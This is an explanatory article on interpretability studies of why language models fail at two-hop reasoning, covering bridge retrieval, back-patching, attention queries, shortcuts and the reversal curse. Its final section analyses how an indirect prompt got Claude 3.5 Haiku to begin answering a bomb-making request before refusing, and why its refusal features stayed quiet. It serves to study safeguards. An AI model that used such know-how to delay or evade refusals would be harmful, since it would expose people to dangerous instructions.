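Another measure in the same work was more informative. The researchers changed facts stored in three models, asked two-hop questions that depended on the changes, and checked whether the model's internal state at the bridge looked more like the new entity or the old one. With three of the editing methods, the models correctly answered 36–45% of the questions where the state looked like the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14–24% of the others. The state at the bridge therefore predicts success, but the models still failed on more than half of the questions where it looked right.

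Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a third method, Patchscopes. It copies an internal state into a second prompt for describing an entity, and the researchers read the resulting description. Their questions had the form "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The table compares questions the models answered correctly with those they got wrong even though they could recall both facts. For each group, it shows how often Patchscopes found the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" and the average layer where the bridge first appeared.

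| Model | Found, answered | Found, failed | Layer, answered | Layer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In three of the six models, the bridge was about as easy to find on failed questions as on answered ones. Failure to retrieve the bridge may explain some errors in the other three, but it can't be the main cause in all six.

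### Running out of layers

Biran and colleagues proposed that the models retrieve the bridge too late. When the models answered a question, the bridge usually appeared in early layers, and the answer appeared at the last token in later layers. If the bridge appears late, the layers that store the second fact may already have run.

The last two columns of the table support this only partly. The bridge came later on failed questions in four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers. LLaMA 3 8B fits best. On failed questions, its bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average, but information that affected the output had already started moving to the last token at layer 7.5. On answered questions, the bridge came first, at layer 8.9, and the movement started at layer 10.2. However, one test for this movement was looser on failed questions. It counted any change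 in the generated text, whereas on answered questions the answer had to become wrong. This could make the movement seem earlier on failed questions.

To test their explanation, the researchers used a method they call back-patching. They ran the model on a question and recorded the internal state at one token in a later layer. They then ran the same question again with this state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the early layers could process a state that may already contain the bridge. Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

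These figures count a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If every pair had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by luck and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because successful patches at the last token mostly moved a state from a late layer to an early one, as we would expect if the model needed more time. But we can't read the percentages as the share of failures that lateness caused, because extra processing could also help a model that had never retrieved the bridge.

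Later work shows that results depend heavily on the choice of layers. In *Auto-Patching* (2025), moving a state back by five layers worked best when the state came from around layers 10 to 12. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated back-patching up to ten times in models that process both images and text. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of task and model, probably because the states became increasingly unlike those the layers had learned to process. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a related method, back-attention, which lets lower layers use what higher layers computed at other tokens. It substantially improved multi-hop accuracy.

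Liu and colleagues question whether models work through a chain of facts in order. When Llama 3 8B was given four-hop questions, Patchscopes could decode the final answer at the prompt's last token from layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge became decodable later, at layer 5.6, at the token naming the subject. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers pick out the answer. They think back-patching works because it restores some of this early recall.

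They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so Biran and colleagues' account may still hold there. The model also may not use an answer that can be read from an early layer. Liu and colleagues attribute failures to weak early recall and to later layers that don't bring out the answer strongly enough. The second part of this explanation comes close to restating that the model got the question wrong.

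### Looking in the wrong place

Retrieving the bridge early doesn't help if attention doesn't connect it to the second fact. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, studied this failure in Ouro, a family of looped language models, which run the same stack of layers several times (four in this case) and can give an answer after each loop. Because the layers are the same in every loop, a state from the third loop has an exact counterpart in the first, so the researchers didn't have to search for a suitable pair of layers.

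The prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours, with sentences such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". A two-hop question asks the model to name the colour in Bob's box. After one loop, the two Ouro models correctly answered at least 95% of the single-hop questions but only 58% and 65% of the two-hop questions. After three loops, they correctly answered 94% and 99.5% of the two-hop questions.

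For the questions that only the third loop got right, the researchers replaced the first loop's queries at the last token, which determine where its attention heads attend, with those from the third loop. They changed nothing else in the first loop, including at earlier tokens. This corrected 90% of the errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about what guessing would give.

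The facts at the earlier tokens must therefore have been usable after one loop, and the last token was mostly attending to the wrong positions. To find out what the new queries contained, the researchers took them from a prompt in which the same person had a different box. The models then named the colour that this other box had in the current prompt in 45% and 48% of cases, and gave the answer from the prompt the queries came from in only 13% and 8%. The queries thus seem to specify which box to look up more than what the answer is, although about a third of the larger model's answers followed the position of a line in the text instead.

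This is better evidence than back-patching provides, because the researchers fixed the intervention in advance and used a suitable control. How far it applies to other models is uncertain. On natural questions, the correction was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. Moving late queries to earlier layers in two ordinary models barely helped. In the smaller Ouro model, the intervention changed only which of four candidate colours ranked highest, since the model wouldn't have written any colour after one loop.

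### When a shortcut answers instead

A model can also answer a two-hop question without using the bridge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it gives the right answer without working out the year. To prevent this, they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

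Biran and colleagues removed part of each question and excluded the question if the model still answered correctly. For example, they excluded a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt was only "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that uses a shortcut like this can answer without the bridge feature, so this easy check is worth running before we try to explain why the feature was silent.

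When the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, an ordinary attribution graph should show it. It is harder to tell whether the chain would have worked without the shortcut, but we can test this by switching off the features that promote the wrong answer. If the right answer replaces it, both hops worked and the shortcut outweighed them. If another wrong answer appears, something else is missing too.

### Layers that never learned the second fact

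In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch so they would know exactly what the models had seen. Their data contained 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts about them. A model saw every fact on its own, but the two-hop questions it trained on used only 95% of the facts. The researchers then tested it on questions that used the remaining 5%.

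The model learned to answer questions that used one of these reserved facts as the first hop. But when a reserved fact was the second hop, the model's accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could state the fact when asked directly.

The model had eight layers, and by the fifth it had usually retrieved the bridge. For a single fact, the fifth layer already represented the answer, and the layers above only had to turn it into an output. The researchers showed this by predicting the final state from the fifth layer's state with a linear formula, which worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore did not need to learn the reserved facts. When a question needed one as its second hop, the fact was available only in layers that had already run.

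This confirms that the mechanism Biran and colleagues proposed can occur, at least in a toy model. It also shows that "too late" and "never learned" can describe the same failure, because the model learned the fact in some layers but not in others. Turning on the bridge feature in the upper layers would not help, since it is already active.

Two remedies worked. The first trained the upper layers directly on the reserved facts, using internal states instead of words as input. The second ran the same four layers twice, so the second hop could use the facts stored for the first. The looped model answered 97% of the questions whose second hop was a reserved fact and 84% of those where both hops were reserved facts. On natural-language questions, the figures were 79% and 66%. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes another way to feed intermediate results back into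 a model, which brought its two-hop accuracy close to its accuracy with written reasoning.

Language models that learn new facts separately have a similar problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled up to 97% of single facts about a held-out group of people but almost never combined them to answer questions such as when someone's friend was born. A likely reason is that real facts occur in many contexts during training, so more layers learn to use them. Neither result proves this, because real and invented facts differ in other ways too.

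### The reversal curse

Sometimes the link is missing from the weights. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't complete "Bob's wife is". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse and usually describe it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A".

Some of these failures are reasonable. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" changes meaning when we swap the two terms. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more carefully. If the model learns that A stands in relation R to B, we should test it on the inverse relation, and only where the original fact supports it. "Husband" and "wife" meet this condition, so we can fairly expect the model to answer in their case.

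Suppose a feature that promotes "Alice" has a threshold of 1.0. On the prompt "Bob's wife is", a feature for Bob has an activation of 5, but its connection to the "Alice" feature has a strength of only 0.02. It contributes 0.1, so the "Alice" feature falls 0.9 short of firing. In the other direction, a feature for Alice with the same activation might connect to a feature that promotes "Bob" with a strength of 0.6. It would contribute 3.0, and the model would answer correctly.

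The prompt about Bob's wife alone would show an undriven feature, no suppressor, and sources that all seem to be working. We couldn't tell from it whether the model lacks the fact entirely or only in this direction. The prompt about Alice's husband shows that the model has learned the fact. The two prompts together don't explain why one connection is strong and the other weak, because that difference arose during training. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the connection from "Alice" to "Bob" but doesn't require one from "Bob" to "Alice".

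To explain this kind of silence, researchers have to change the training and see whether the silence goes away. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model answered almost no reversed questions after training on forward facts alone, but it answered 50% after training on a modified dataset. This shows that the reversal curse depends on the training data as well as on the type of model.

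A correct answer to a reversed question doesn't prove that the model learned the reverse link. *RECALL* (2025) found that phrases that recur in the training text can lead a model from a later passage back to an earlier one. The model can then reach the answer by continuing forwards through text it remembers.

### A refusal that came late

Lindsey and colleagues examined the case that best shows the limits of these methods, a prompt that gets Claude 3.5 Haiku to start answering a request for bomb-making instructions. Haiku refuses the same request when a user makes it directly. With the indirect prompt, it wrote the word "bomb" and gave one sentence of information before refusing to go into detail.

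For the direct request, the attribution graph shows that features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to the refusal. The indirect prompt was worded so that Haiku did not represent the subject of the request until it had written the word "bomb" itself. That explains why it didn't refuse immediately, but once the word was in the text, Haiku could have stopped.

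The graphs for the next few words showed simple processes such as copying and grammar. They contained no strong path towards refusing and couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed quiet, so the researchers looked by hand for features related to harmful requests at the word "bomb". They found two plausible candidates that were weak rather than silent, firing at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request.

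A better clue was that the "making a bomb" features did not fire when Haiku first wrote "bomb" but did a few words later, once it had restated the request in its own sentence. The researchers suggested that Haiku had represented the subject and the request for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had failed to join them. This would be a failure of transport, with the request and its subject at different places in the text.

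To test this, the researchers turned on one of the "making a bomb" features at the first "bomb", at ten times the activation it reached later. Features for harmful requests became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. For comparison, the researchers also turned on early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. At the strengths they tried, these features raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%, although the features sometimes made Haiku refuse before the next sentence.

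The experiment shows that Haiku could still have refused at that point, and that a signal joining the request to its subject can trigger the refusal. The features for harmful requests were working but lacked input, and the comparison makes it unlikely that Haiku only needed a stronger reminder of bombs.

It is less certain that the missing feature explains the delay, mainly because the intervention was stronger than natural, and we don't know whether the feature would have caused a refusal at a natural strength. When the "making a bomb" features did fire a few words later, at roughly 80% of their level on the direct request, the probability of refusing at the next word was only about 5%. But Haiku was mid-sentence by then, which seems to have made stopping harder, so the features might still have caused a refusal if they had fired earlier. A fairer test would set the whole group of features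 to their level on the direct request at the moment Haiku first writes "bomb".

The failure of attention is still a hypothesis. Forcing the feature on bypasses whatever should have activated it, so the result would be the same if the heads had attended correctly and a later step had failed. The intervention produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so part of the path to the refusal also runs through attention and lies outside the graph. QK attributions, a method Anthropic's researchers developed later, could show whether the heads at "bomb" attended less to the request than they do when a user asks directly.

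Something similar happened when Haiku finally refused. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help it switch from complying to refusing. When the researchers set these features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, usually without the word "However". When they set the features to zero but let attention change, Haiku kept complying, so the graph with fixed attention would have led to the wrong prediction.

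The case also rests on a single prompt, and the researchers do not give a rate for the immediate refusals. Small changes to the wording made Haiku likely to refuse after only a few words. Haiku was evidently close to refusing, so a modest influence could have changed the outcome, and the missing feature may have been only one of several such influences.
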